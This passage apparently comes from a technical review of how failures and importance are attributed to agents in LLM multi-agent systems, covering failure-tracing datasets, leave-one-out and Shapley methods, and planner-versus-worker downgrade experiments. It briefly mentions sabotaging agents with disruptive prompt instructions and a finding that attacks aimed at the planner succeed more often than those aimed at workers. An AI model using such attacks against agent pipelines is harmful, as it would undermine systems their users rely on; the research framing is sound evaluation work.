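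Zhu and colleagues traced failures to individual agents in four systems they built, for research reports, coding, web browsing and document retrieval. Each system used GPT-4o as the coordinator and GPT-4 or GPT-4o as workers. Annotators attributed 67.7% of failures to the coordinator on average. Its share was above half in all four systems and highest in document retrieval, at 79.0%. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many failures they labelled.

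*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different pattern in TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs. Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under a coordinator, produced 91 of the runs, and Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 85. The other 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. Components that act on the outside world, for example by browsing websites or editing code, accounted for roughly half or more of the failures. Coordinators and planners accounted for 18% to 29%.

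Who&When, an earlier dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems, shows a similar pattern (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*). In its logs from Magentic-One, the web-browsing agent made more of the decisive errors than any other agent, including the coordinator.

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the conflict. Who&When and most of TraceElephant use GAIA and AssistantBench, whose questions often require agents to browse the open web, where pages can fail to load or contain unexpected material. Zhu and colleagues also used those tests, but added others with more controlled environments, such as short programming problems. Even in their study, the workers' share was highest in the web-browsing system, at 36.2%, because of invalid image links and unexpected page content.

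The type of system explains less, because Zhu and colleagues modelled their coding system on Magentic-One and annotators still blamed its coordinator for most failures. However, Zhu and colleagues used their own version of the design, while Chen, Wang and colleagues ran the official one.

The rules for assigning blame also vary, and can lead to different conclusions about the same run. In the table, the first run fails because the coordinator asks for budgets and the workers correctly report them. In the second, the Turin worker misreads a figure, and the coordinator accepts it despite explicit instructions to check the figures.

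| Rule for assigning blame | Coordinator asks for budgets | Worker misreads a figure and coordinator accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest error whose correction would have saved the run (Zhang and colleagues) | Coordinator | Worker |
| The point at which failure became inevitable, including a missed duty to correct an error (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | Coordinator | Coordinator |
| Planning and routing errors to the coordinator, tool-use errors to the workers (Zhu and colleagues) | Coordinator | Unclear |

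The rule that Zhu and colleagues used doesn't clearly cover a worker that calls the right tool but misunderstands the result. They also point out that when a worker fails, the coordinator often has to revise the plan with a longer, messier context. If the new plan fails, the failure looks like the coordinator's. They think this partly explains the coordinator's high share of failures.

The other two rules have their own biases, but neither obviously spares coordinators. Choosing the earliest decisive error should put more blame on the agent that acts first, which is usually the coordinator. Blaming a missed correction should also put more blame on the coordinator where it is responsible for checking reports. Yet under both rules, the agents dealing with the outside world received the most blame. For tasks on the open web, this makes the finding from TraceElephant and Who&When more convincing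 than the 67.7% figure. However, none of the three studies labelled the same runs under different rules, so we can only guess how much the rules matter.

The labels are also uncertain. TraceElephant's annotators reached an agreement of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, before they settled the uncertain cases together. The experts who labeled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. In TraceElephant, coordinators and planners receive a minority of the blame, which is in some tension with another of its results. The decisive errors in Magentic-One and SWE-Agent cluster in the early steps, which Chen, Wang and colleagues link to initial planning and routing.

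### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Reading failure logs by hand is slow. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, and sometimes had to revisit the websites an agent had used to check whether the missing information was there. A builder with thousands of failed runs would need to automate most of this work.

Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o and asked it to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for finding the step was right in 14.2%. The model was most accurate on the agent when it read the whole log at once, and usually most accurate on the step when it read one step at a time. On the Magentic-One logs, the best of the three basic methods found the right step 8.8% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. In the longest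 logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step was close to zero.

Those logs contained what each agent wrote but not everything it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues also recorded the inputs and each system's design and configuration. A diagnostic agent that could search these records correctly identified the agent at fault in 65.9% of cases and the step at fault in 30.3%. When it could also rerun the system from a suspected step to test its diagnosis, the figures rose to 66.7% and 33.3%. They fell to 60.6% and 27.6% when it didn't have the correct answer to the original task, which builders often don't have either.

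Most of the improvement over Who&When seems to come from the fuller records. When Chen, Wang and colleagues removed the inputs and system information, the agent that searched the logs without rerunning the system fell to 54% and 17%, close to the earlier results. The inputs probably help reveal planning mistakes because a worker's correct report on a budget looks like a success until someone compares the instruction it received with the user's question. Newer models may do better, since the strongest ones tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025.

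Early errors are especially hard to trace. In the Magentic-One logs from TraceElephant, automatic tracing found the right step for 8% of errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. A coordinator that divides the task wrongly usually does so near the start, so automatic tracing may be least reliable for errors in the coordinator's most important job.

Automatic tracing is more reliable across many runs than on a single run. All three basic methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors in Magentic-One, even though they were often wrong about individual cases. A builder could therefore use automatic tracing to find where failures tend to occur, but shouldn't rely on it to explain a particular failure.

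### The agent that errs most and the agent that costs most to downgrade

A failure log can show which agent makes the most mistakes with the current models. That may not be the agent for which switching to a weaker model would harm the pipeline's results the most.

Suppose the research assistant's coordinator does its part correctly on 90% of tasks, and the workers succeed on 70% of those, mostly because some city websites block automated visitors. The system then succeeds on 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% of tasks and fails on 37 of every 100. If annotators attribute each failure to the earliest decisive error, they will assign 10 of the 37 to the coordinator and 27, or 73%, to the workers.

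Now the builder tries weaker models. A website that blocks a strong model also blocks a weak one, so downgrading only the workers lowers their success rate from 70% to 66%, and the system's success rate from 63% to 59.4%. Planning is harder for a weaker model, so downgrading only the coordinator lowers its success rate from 90% to 60%, and the system's to 42%. The system's success rate falls by 21 percentage points with a weaker coordinator and by less than 4 with weaker workers, even though the workers cause nearly three quarters of the original failures.

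In the notation used earlier, the number of errors logged for agent *i* reflects 1 − *p*ᵢ, its chance of failing with its usual model. The harm from a downgrade depends on *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ′, and the log contains no information about *p*ᵢ′, the weaker model's chance of success. An agent that never fails with its usual model won't appear in the failure log, but downgrading it may still do the most harm.

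How blame is distributed also depends on the models in use. After the coordinator's downgrade in this example, 58 of every 100 tasks fail, and the coordinator causes 40 of those failures. Its share of the blame has risen from 27% to 69%, even though the system's design is the same. This could explain some of the disagreement between the published studies, since a coordinator running GPT-4o might get much less of the blame if it ran a stronger model.

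Failure logs are more useful for deciding what to improve. In the original system, perfect workers would raise success from 63% to 90%, while a perfect coordinator would raise it only to 70%. But if the websites are the problem, giving the workers another way to get the data would help more than giving them a better model.

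## Measuring how much one agent matters

Failure logs can't show how much downgrading an agent would reduce the system's performance, so a builder has to change the agent and run the system again to measure it. The result depends on the kind of change, the state of the other agents, and the number of runs.

### What to change

Researchers have studied four main kinds of change, and each answers a different question.

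| Change | What the builder does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Takes the agent out and runs the rest | Can the system do without this agent? |
| Model replacement | Puts a different model behind the agent and keeps its role, instructions and tools | How much does the result depend on this agent's model? |
| Better instructions | Rewrites the agent's instructions and keeps its model | How much could better instructions here improve the result? |
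| Imagined removal | Leaves the system as it is and asks a model to predict the result without the agent | What does a model expect a removal to do? |

A downgrade is one form of model replacement. Many papers call removal ablation.

The effect of removing an agent is hard to interpret when the system can't run without it. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a stock-trading system in which three analysts feed three agents that make the positive, negative and neutral cases, and a trader then decides. A version without the trader makes no trades, so the method rules out such versions without running them. Skipping them and reusing earlier outputs together cut model calls by more than 80%. But as Lu and colleagues point out, giving such versions a score of zero confuses how much an agent contributes to the task with whether the system can run at all.

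Model replacement avoids this problem because the role stays filled. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, used it inside single agents, replacing the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules in every combination. Jiang and colleagues used it for a planner and an executor, where four pairings of weak and strong models cover every case.

Researchers can also measure an agent's importance by sabotaging it. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) does this by adding disruptive instructions to agents' prompts. In one workflow, the last agent only merged and formatted the others' work, so it earned little credit for the content of the answer, but sabotaging it still made the score fall sharply. Sabotage shows how much damage an agent could do. A weaker model in the same role may do far less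 damage, since formatting is easy.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The builder also has to choose the state of the other agents. Let *N* be the set of all *n* agents. Let *v*(*C*) be the end-to-end success when the agents in *C* are in their usual state and the builder has removed or changed all the others. The success of the normal system, written *S* earlier, is then *v*(*N*).

Leave-one-out changes one agent and keeps the rest as they are:

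*L*ᵢ = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

For a downgrade, this is the drop *S* − *S*ᵢ. Measuring it for all *n* agents requires *n* + 1 versions of the system, the normal one and one for each changed agent.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation, also covers cases in which other agents have changed. Imagine starting with every agent removed or changed, and restoring them one at a time in a random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average rise in success at the moment of its return:

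*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*C*|! × (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*C* with *i*) − *v*(*C*) ]

The sum covers every set *C* that doesn't contain agent *i*, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the agents in *C* return before *i*. The agents' values add up to the difference between the normal system and one with every agent changed. Agents that play the same part get equal values, and an agent that never makes a difference gets zero.

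The Shapley value takes more work to compute than leave-one-out because it requires testing all 2ⁿ combinations of n agents. The research assistant, with its five agents, would need 6 versions for leave-one-out and 32 for the Shapley value.

A builder who wants to downgrade a single agent needs only leave-one-out, which measures the effect of that change. The Shapley value is more useful when several agents might change or when one might be compensating for another.

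### How a backup hides a role's importance

Suppose a system has two identical agents, A and B. It solves 60% of tasks with either agent alone or with both, and none without them.

Leave-one-out subtracts the pair's score with one agent missing from its score with both. Here that is 60 − 60 = 0 for each agent. A builder who concluded that neither agent matters, and removed both, would have a system that never succeeds.

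The Shapley value averages each agent's contribution over the two orders in which A and B can return. A raises success from 0 to 60% if it returns first and adds nothing if it returns second, so its value is (60 + 0) / 2 = 30 percentage points. B's value is also 30 points.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu give the same kind of example with three agents, any of which can earn the full 14 points alone. They also tested the effect on a medical question-answering system by duplicating every agent. The rank correlation between leave-one-out and the Shapley value, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, fell from 0.575 to zero.

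However, a Shapley value alone doesn't reveal that a backup exists. Compare the identical agents with two agents that are both necessary:

| | Either agent alone | Both agents | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each can replace the other | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 30 points |
| The system needs both | 0% | 60% | 60 points | 30 points |

The Shapley values are the same for both pairs, although only the first pair can lose an agent without harm. A low leave-one-out score combined with a high Shapley value suggests that a role has a backup.

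It takes less testing to find such a role by changing all the agents that share it at once. In both rows of the table, removing the pair lowers the score by 60 points. This method needs only one extra version per shared role, and builders would probably change such agents together anyway. It can still miss a backup in a different role, such as a coordinator that can do its own searches.

### Removing the coordinator and replacing its model

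Lu and colleagues compared all four kinds of change on the same systems. They used four benchmarks:

- PlanCraft, which involves crafting items in a text version of Minecraft
- WorkBench, which consists of office tasks with calendars, email and customer records
- BrowseComp-Plus, which asks research questions about a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents
- LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming-contest problems

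For each benchmark, they built a team of four or five specialised workers and ran it in the four topologies described earlier, adding a coordinator in the centralised and hybrid ones. Every agent used GPT-5.4. For model replacement, they substituted GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model also from OpenAI. They estimated each agent's importance on 100 tasks per benchmark, with three runs of each version.

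| Agent | Removal | Model replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Loss of 16 to 34 points | From a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3 |
| Coder (LiveCodeBench) | Loss of 62 and 64 points in the independent and decentralised forms | A loss in all four topologies |
| All agents, median size of effect | 2.6 points | 1.2 points |

These figures are Shapley values, so they average over teams in which other agents were missing or replaced, as well as complete teams. Removing the coordinator from a complete team can lower the success rate by more than the average. On BrowseComp-Plus, complete teams with a coordinator solved 42% to 49% of tasks. If such a team solves nothing without its coordinator, removing the coordinator lowers its success rate from that level to zero. The average is lower because a coordinator adds less to a team that already lacks some of its workers.

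The coder was indispensable because no other agent could write or edit the program. Its Shapley value was close to the whole team's success rate, which averaged about 64% across the topologies, so the planner, tester and reviewer probably added little in the independent and decentralised teams.

The coordinator was clearly indispensable, but it was not the capability bottleneck. GPT-OSS-120B was worse than GPT-5.4 at some of the work, since using it for every agent lowered success by 18 to 22 points in the hybrid LiveCodeBench team and the decentralised PlanCraft team. The coordinator's job in these systems was probably easy. It had to write exactly one sub-task for each worker, the workers already had fixed roles, and the software used a generic plan if it couldn't read the coordinator's. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, the coordinator had to work out a chain of sub-questions itself,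 and a much smaller model lowered accuracy by 11 points.

The size of the downgrade probably matters too. Lu and colleagues repeated their tests on teams of cheaper models, with substitutes such as Llama-3.1-8B. As they replaced more agents, success held up longer when the coordinator kept its original model. Their main result is therefore good evidence that a moderately weaker coordinator can be enough when the workers' roles are fixed, but not that any coordinator is enough.

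Their finding that removal concentrates importance in a few agents, while replacement spreads it out, also has exceptions. They measured the spread on a scale where 1 means that every agent matters equally. In the centralised PlanCraft team, Shapley values gave 0.58 for removal and 0.93 for replacement. Leave-one-out gave the opposite order, 0.53 for removal and 0.39 for replacement, and the order was also reversed in the centralised WorkBench team. When most replacements change success by only a point or two, chance can easily determine which agent seems to dominate.

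### Asking a model to imagine the removal

Actually removing each agent to measure its effect takes a lot of computation because the system has to run again each time. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shortcut for debates, in which agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After the debate, the method prompts the remaining agents to rethink the question while disregarding one agent's response. Testing one agent this way uses a number of tokens (the chunks of text that models process) proportional to the number of agents, whereas running a new debate without that agent uses a number proportional to the rounds times the square of the number of agents.

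They tested this on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short biographies, with groups of three to five agents. When they left out a strong agent, the shortcut correctly predicted the direction of change in the group's score in six of nine cases. In the three-agent maths debate, it predicted a gain of 5 points, but actually removing the agent lowered the score by 0.4. One likely weakness is that the agents have already read the answer they are supposed to disregard and may have built on it.

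Lu and colleagues tested a different version, in which a separate judge model predicts how the system would perform without certain agents. On PlanCraft, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the judge predicted success where the reduced team failed. More capable judges weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 overestimated success more than the smaller GPT-5-mini did, and having the judge follow a detailed rubric or revise its answer didn't consistently help.

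The judges were better at ranking the reduced teams than at predicting their scores. Their rankings correlated with the real ones at 0.67 to 0.80 in the centralised PlanCraft system, but at −0.08 to 0.14 in the hybrid system. Rankings from real removals also varied between repeated runs, agreeing with one another at only 0.76 to 0.86.

Predictions were most accurate for independent LiveCodeBench teams, where removing the coder leaves nobody to write the program. That failure is easy to foresee without a test. But judging every combination on PlanCraft cost about $27, compared with $705 for running them all, so imagined removal may still be useful for deciding what to test first.

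### What leave-one-out saves

In experiments by Lu and colleagues, Shapley values took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as real leave-one-out tests. For model replacement on PlanCraft, leave-one-out cost $193 per run across the four topologies, and the Shapley value cost $912.

The two methods ranked the agents fairly similarly, with an average correlation of 0.82 for removal and 0.66 for replacement. Part of the agreement for removal came from obviously essential agents. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in place and compared only the others, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average.

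Agreement was especially poor on WorkBench, where two workers had the same role and tools for customer records and email. The correlation for removal was only 0.50 in the independent team and 0.10 in the decentralised team. Most agents there had leave-one-out scores near zero, as in the example of the two identical agents.

To see whether such differences matter in practice, Lu and colleagues changed agents one after another, starting with those whose change seemed most helpful, and averaged the success rate over all stages. The average was only 0.4 points lower with the leave-one-out ranking than with the Shapley ranking. This slightly understates the difference, because the average includes the first stage, with no agents changed, and the last, with all of them changed, where the order can't matter. Even so, the largest gap in any setting was 4 points, so leave-one-out is a reasonable default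 when no two agents do the same job.

On WorkBench, removing the top-ranked agent raised success by 3.5 points and cut token use by 26.5%. Replacing the models of one to three agents also raised success, by 1.5 to 6.5 points, but increased token use by 19% to 73%. Switching to a model with a lower price per token may therefore save less money than the price difference alone would.

### Choosing which agent to improve

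An agent that the system depends on heavily isn't necessarily the best one to improve. When Lu and colleagues used an automatic method to rewrite the agents' instructions, the LiveCodeBench coder gained only 2 to 3 points, although removing it was disastrous.

Xia and colleagues calculate each agent's Shapley value by removing agents, then rewrite the instructions of the agent with the lowest value. A low value can mean that the agent is doing its job badly, but it can also mean that the job is unimportant, in which case better instructions won't help much.

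Lu and colleagues compared the removal-based method with directly measuring the effect of the better instructions. When they improved one agent, choosing it by removal gave an average success rate of 44.2%, compared with 48.0% for leave-one-out with the new instructions and 49.1% for the corresponding Shapley value. The leave-one-out version also used 12% fewer tokens than the removal-based method to choose the agent. The same logic favours testing a proposed downgrade directly over relying on removal results.

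### Different substitutes and different metrics

A substitute model's size does not reliably predict its effect on a team's success. Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, in PlanCraft teams running Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. With up to three agents replaced, Llama-3.1-8B kept success near the original level. The Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, did about equally well and ended up 5 to 6 points below it.

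The smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, produced almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent. The ranking of the agents also varied with the substitute, mainly among the less important agents. A result such as "the coordinator can use a weaker model" is therefore incomplete without the name of the weaker model.

The choice of metric can even reverse the ranking of agents by importance. Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, a system in which agents acting as doctors and reviewers discuss a medical case. They replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen 3.5 (27B) in one role at a time, then measured accuracy on diagnostic questions and scores on medical ethics questions. The roles ranked in almost opposite order on the two measures. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 points. Replacing the safety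 reviewer's model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8.

Three agents seemed to hurt the ethics score. Replacing their models raised the score by 4 points without lowering diagnostic accuracy, but removing agents chosen in the same way lowered the score by 4.6 points. The roles were useful even though the models in them were a poor fit. The test had only 100 diagnostic questions and 200 ethics questions, so a 1-point change in diagnostic accuracy is about one question per run.

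### When another agent takes over the job

The effect of removing an agent also depends on whether another agent can do its work. *PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) studied a system that answers questions such as "Which area in Washington has the most electric cars?" from public datasets. One agent clarifies the question, a second finds a dataset, a third analyses it and a fourth writes the report. The researchers removed one agent at a time and let the coordinator take over its work. They did this with five models and 50 questions, and a judge model compared each report with the full system's report.

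The system often produced no meaningful output without the agent that finds data or the one that analyses it, so these two agents resemble single points of failure. When the agent that clarifies the question or the one that writes the report was missing, the system still produced a report, but with less detail or with inconsistencies.

The evidence for such a sharp division is weak. Montazeri and colleagues report 243 to 280 instances of complete failure, which they identified from the judge's explanations. Five models and 50 questions give only 250 runs per missing agent, so 280 can't be the number of failed runs for one agent. The judge gave a separate explanation for each of four criteria, so they may have counted a single bad report several times.

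Some of the comparisons also don't fit total failure well. With GPT-4o Mini, the full system won only 42% of the factual consistency comparisons against the version without the analysis agent. If that version had usually produced nothing, it should have lost nearly every time.

The effect of removing an agent also varied by model. With GPT-OSS-120B, the full system won 96% to 100% of comparisons against the version without the report writer, and 80% to 96% against the version without the analysis agent. There are no Grok 3 Mini results for the version without the report writer, which Montazeri and colleagues take as a sign that this model can't produce a report without that agent. These results suggest that whether removing an agent stops the work or only makes it worse depends on both the agent and the model that has to take over.

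In LiveCodeBench, no remaining agent had the coder's tools, but in *PublicAgent* the coordinator could attempt the removed agent's job itself. *PublicAgent* therefore shows how much a separate agent adds. The researchers would have had to stop the coordinator from stepping in to show how much the system needs the job done. They never removed the coordinator, so the study contains no evidence about how much the system depends on it.

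### What a downgrade test should report

Anyone reporting a downgrade test should name the original model, the substitute and the models behind the other agents, because a worker agent may be able to follow one planner's instructions but not another's. They should also say whether the software has a fallback, such as the generic plan in the systems Lu and colleagues built. The tasks should be ones the pipeline will do in practice, and both versions of the pipeline should attempt the same tasks, so that the effect of harder tasks isn't mistaken for the effect of a worse model.

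The metric needs a clear definition too, especially when a language model does the grading. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu had a judge model grade the same medical answers three times at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. The three verdicts on the full team's answer disagreed for about 5% of the grading criteria. When answers from parts of the team were included, the verdicts disagreed at least once for 22% of the criteria.

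The system itself also varies from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks without changing anything. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. A builder who ran each version once could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of a downgrade.

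The number of runs needed depends on the size of the drop that matters. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the success rate between runs and *δ* is the drop to detect, each version needs about

15.7 × (*σ* / *δ*)²

runs for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, that means 9 runs for a drop of 2 points and 36 for a drop of 1 point.

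If task outcomes vary independently, a score on 100 tasks has about 2.2 times the standard deviation of a score on 500. Three runs of 100 tasks would then reliably detect only drops of about 8 points or more. Lu and colleagues used three runs of 100 tasks, so a leave-one-out difference of 3 or 4 points in their data could well be due to chance. Their Shapley values are steadier because each one averages over many more versions of the system.

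Other benchmarks can be even noisier. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which compares methods for improving agents automatically, estimates that detecting a gap of 1.2 points takes 33 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench and 181 on Terminal-Bench. Detecting a gap of 6.6 points takes only two to six. A few runs can therefore be enough to find a large bottleneck, but showing that a downgrade is harmless takes many.

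More runs reduce the random variation on the chosen tasks, but they don't show how the system would do on other tasks. A few unusual tasks can also have a large effect on the overall result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 overall but by 0.300 on one task. A confidence interval for the drop should therefore account for both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs.

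A complete result for the research assistant might look like this invented example: "We replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-OSS-120B in the coordinator and kept GPT-5.4 in every other role. On 200 city comparisons, with five runs per version, the share of fully correct answers fell from 63% to 42%, a drop of 21 points (95% confidence interval: 15 to 27)."

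## Experiments in which the planner matters most

In the teams that Lu and colleagues tested, using a moderately weaker model as the coordinator changed little. In several other experiments, a weak model did the most harm as the planner. These experiments covered factual searches, office tasks, live websites and satellite images, and their results differ on how much more the planner matters than the workers.

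### Searching for facts

Cai and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled of these experiments. Their system answers questions from an archived copy of Wikipedia, and most of the questions take more than one step, like the one about the earl's paternal grandmother. They used 3,869 questions from five public collections and ran every configuration four times.

They varied one role at a time. With Qwen3-1.7B as the worker, they tried six models as the coordinator. Then they made DeepSeek-V4-Flash the coordinator and tried the same six models as the worker. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

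| Model in the varied role | Varied as coordinator (worker: Qwen3-1.7B) | Varied as worker (coordinator: DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.86% | 39.18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.04% | 40.01% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.59% | 41.04% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.26% | 40.68% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.94% | 40.45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.18% | 41.77% |

Going from the smallest model to the largest adds 11.3 points in the coordinator's role and 2.6 in the worker's.

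A third agent, which always ran Qwen3-32B, wrote the final answer. Without this control, a stronger coordinator could have raised the score by writing better answers or by using answers learned in training. With no search, DeepSeek matched the reference on 36.65% of the questions, compared with 18.58% for Qwen3-32B, so Cai and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write the answers.

Even with the control, the coordinator can use what it knows, because a model that already knows who the earl's father was can write a better sub-question. Results on PopQA, one of the five collections, suggest that this happened. Its questions need only one lookup, so there is little to divide. A judge model accepted 39.85% of the PopQA answers with the 1.7B coordinator and 38.39% with the 32B one, but 46.70% with DeepSeek. Part of DeepSeek's advantage therefore probably doesn't come from dividing questions well. But the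 asymmetry between the roles also appears without DeepSeek, since replacing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B adds 6.1 points in the coordinator's role and 1.3 in the worker's.

Cai and colleagues never combined the weakest coordinator with a strong worker, but they partly filled this gap with another experiment that used the same model in both roles. With Qwen3-14B as the coordinator, the score was 32.26% with the 1.7B worker and 36.55% with a 14B worker, a gain of 4.3 points. With DeepSeek as the coordinator, the same change of worker gained only 1.5 points. Workers may therefore matter more under a middling coordinator than the main comparison suggests. Under a 4B coordinator, however, a 4B worker did no better than the 1.7B one.

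*AOrchestra* (2026) tested the missing combination in a different system, whose coordinator creates workers as it needs them. With Gemini-3-Flash in every role, accuracy was 80.00%. Replacing only the coordinator with the weaker Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy to 56.97%, which was still higher than the 49.09% Gemini-3-Flash scored working alone.

### Acting through tools

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives workers more to do than search, with 84 tasks in simulated banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. One task is to pay a bill described in a text file, and a program checks whether the right sum went to the right account. The planner can inspect the accounts, calendars and messages but cannot change them. It writes a plan that names each tool and its settings, and the worker carries it out.

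The study paired planners with workers within each of four model families and ran each pair five times. "Utility" is the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the four settings. The worker's model is in brackets, and a dash marks an untested pair.

| Planner | Utility with the largest worker | With the middle worker | With the smallest worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.1 (GPT-5) | 69.4 (GPT-5-mini) | 72.3 (GPT-5-nano) |
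| GPT-5-mini | – | 70.2 (GPT-5-mini) | 71.8 (GPT-5-nano) |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 48.7 (GPT-5-mini) | 57.7 (GPT-5-nano) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.2 (2.5 Pro) | 69.0 (2.5 Flash) | 48.6 (2.0 Flash) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 64.4 (2.5 Flash) | 40.8 (2.0 Flash) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 33.8 (2.5 Flash) | 29.6 (2.0 Flash) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 80.6 (Sonnet 4) | 80.0 (Sonnet 3.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 84.9 (Sonnet 4) | 79.3 (Sonnet 3.7) |
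| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | – | 77.4 (Sonnet 3.7) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.0 (R1) | – | 75.0 (V3) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.1 (R1) | – | 76.2 (V3) |

With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, utility was about 30% with either worker. Starting from Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, switching the planner to 2.0 Flash lowered utility by 30.6 points, but switching the worker also lowered it by 23.5. The difference between the roles was much larger in the GPT family. GPT-5-nano was at least as good a worker as the larger models, but using it as the planner lowered utility by 14 to 22 points.

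The Claude and DeepSeek results weakly suggest that the worker matters more than the planner. With Sonnet 4 as the planner, downgrading the worker to Sonnet 3.7 lowered the score by 5.6 points. Downgrading the planner as well lowered it by only another 1.9. In the DeepSeek system, replacing R1 with V3 lowered the score by 4.0 points in the worker's role and 0.8 in the planner's. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner does more damage than a weak worker, but their evidence for this comes from two models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

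They also found that attacks aimed at the planner generally succeed more often than attacks aimed at the worker.

On live websites, the two roles were closer. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters!*, split the work among three agents. The planner revises the plan at every step and sets the next subgoal, and the actor turns the subgoal into a click, a scroll or some typing. A memory manager supplies examples from earlier successful runs. On tasks from Amazon, Google Maps and the recipe site Allrecipes, they scaled up one agent at a time, using Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters and then Gemini 2.5 Pro. They fitted a line to the results:

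success rate = *α* × log(model size) + *β*

The slope *α* measures how much a larger model helps. *R*² measures how well the line fits, with 1 as a perfect fit.

| Agent scaled | Slope *α* | *β* | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory manager | 5.6 | 12.7 | 0.89 |
| Actor | 12.0 | 13.0 | 0.76 |
| Planner | 16.0 | 12.7 | 0.82 |
| All three together | 15.6 | 18.1 | 0.58 |

If the logarithm is base 10, which fits the study's scores, a planner ten times as large adds 16 percentage points and an actor ten times as large adds 12.

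Wu and colleagues emphasise that scaling the planner alone helps about as much as scaling everything. Scaling the actor alone gives about three quarters of the benefit of scaling everything. The slopes for scaling each role alone add up to 33.6, more than twice the slope for scaling all three together, so the gains overlap and can't simply be divided among the roles.

The slopes are also rough estimates. If the other two agents stayed at one common size, the planner's line should meet the line for all three agents at that size, because the two systems would be identical. Instead, the planner's line stays about 5 points lower throughout. Google hasn't published the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its place on the horizontal axis is a guess. The results support ranking the planner first, the actor second and the memory manager third, but the gap between the first two is modest.

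### Training one role

If a model does badly in a role only because it lacks a particular skill, training it may be cheaper than using a larger model. The small worker in the search system, for example, almost never searched a second time. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 2,168 examples. Some were correct runs in which either the small model or the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched once. The others were runs in which the larger model searched twice and would have failed with one search.

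The trained worker scored 41.81%, compared with 41.77% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the same role, and used 37% fewer tokens. It also matched DeepSeek when a different model, GLM-5.1, was the coordinator (42.54% compared with 42.13%). The worker had to gain only 2.6 points to catch up, but the result means this pipeline did not need a large worker.

Training on a related task didn't help in the same way. Cai and colleagues also tried an existing 8B search model trained to answer whole questions alone. A judge model accepted 54.55% of the resulting answers, compared with 57.38% with the untrained 1.7B worker. Cai and colleagues think the search model tried to plan again when it received a narrow sub-question.

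They left the coordinator untrained, partly because fine-tuning might damage its general abilities. *AOrchestra* did fine-tune its Qwen3-8B coordinator, which raised accuracy from 56.97% to 68.48% and recovered half of the accuracy lost in the downgrade.

Wu and colleagues compared training the planner with training the actor, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Averaged over four websites, success was 48% after training only the planner, 40% after training only the actor, and 41% after training one shared model for both roles. Most of the planner's lead came from Amazon, where success was 68.3% after training only the planner and 48.8% after training only the actor. On Google Maps, all three methods scored 58.5%.

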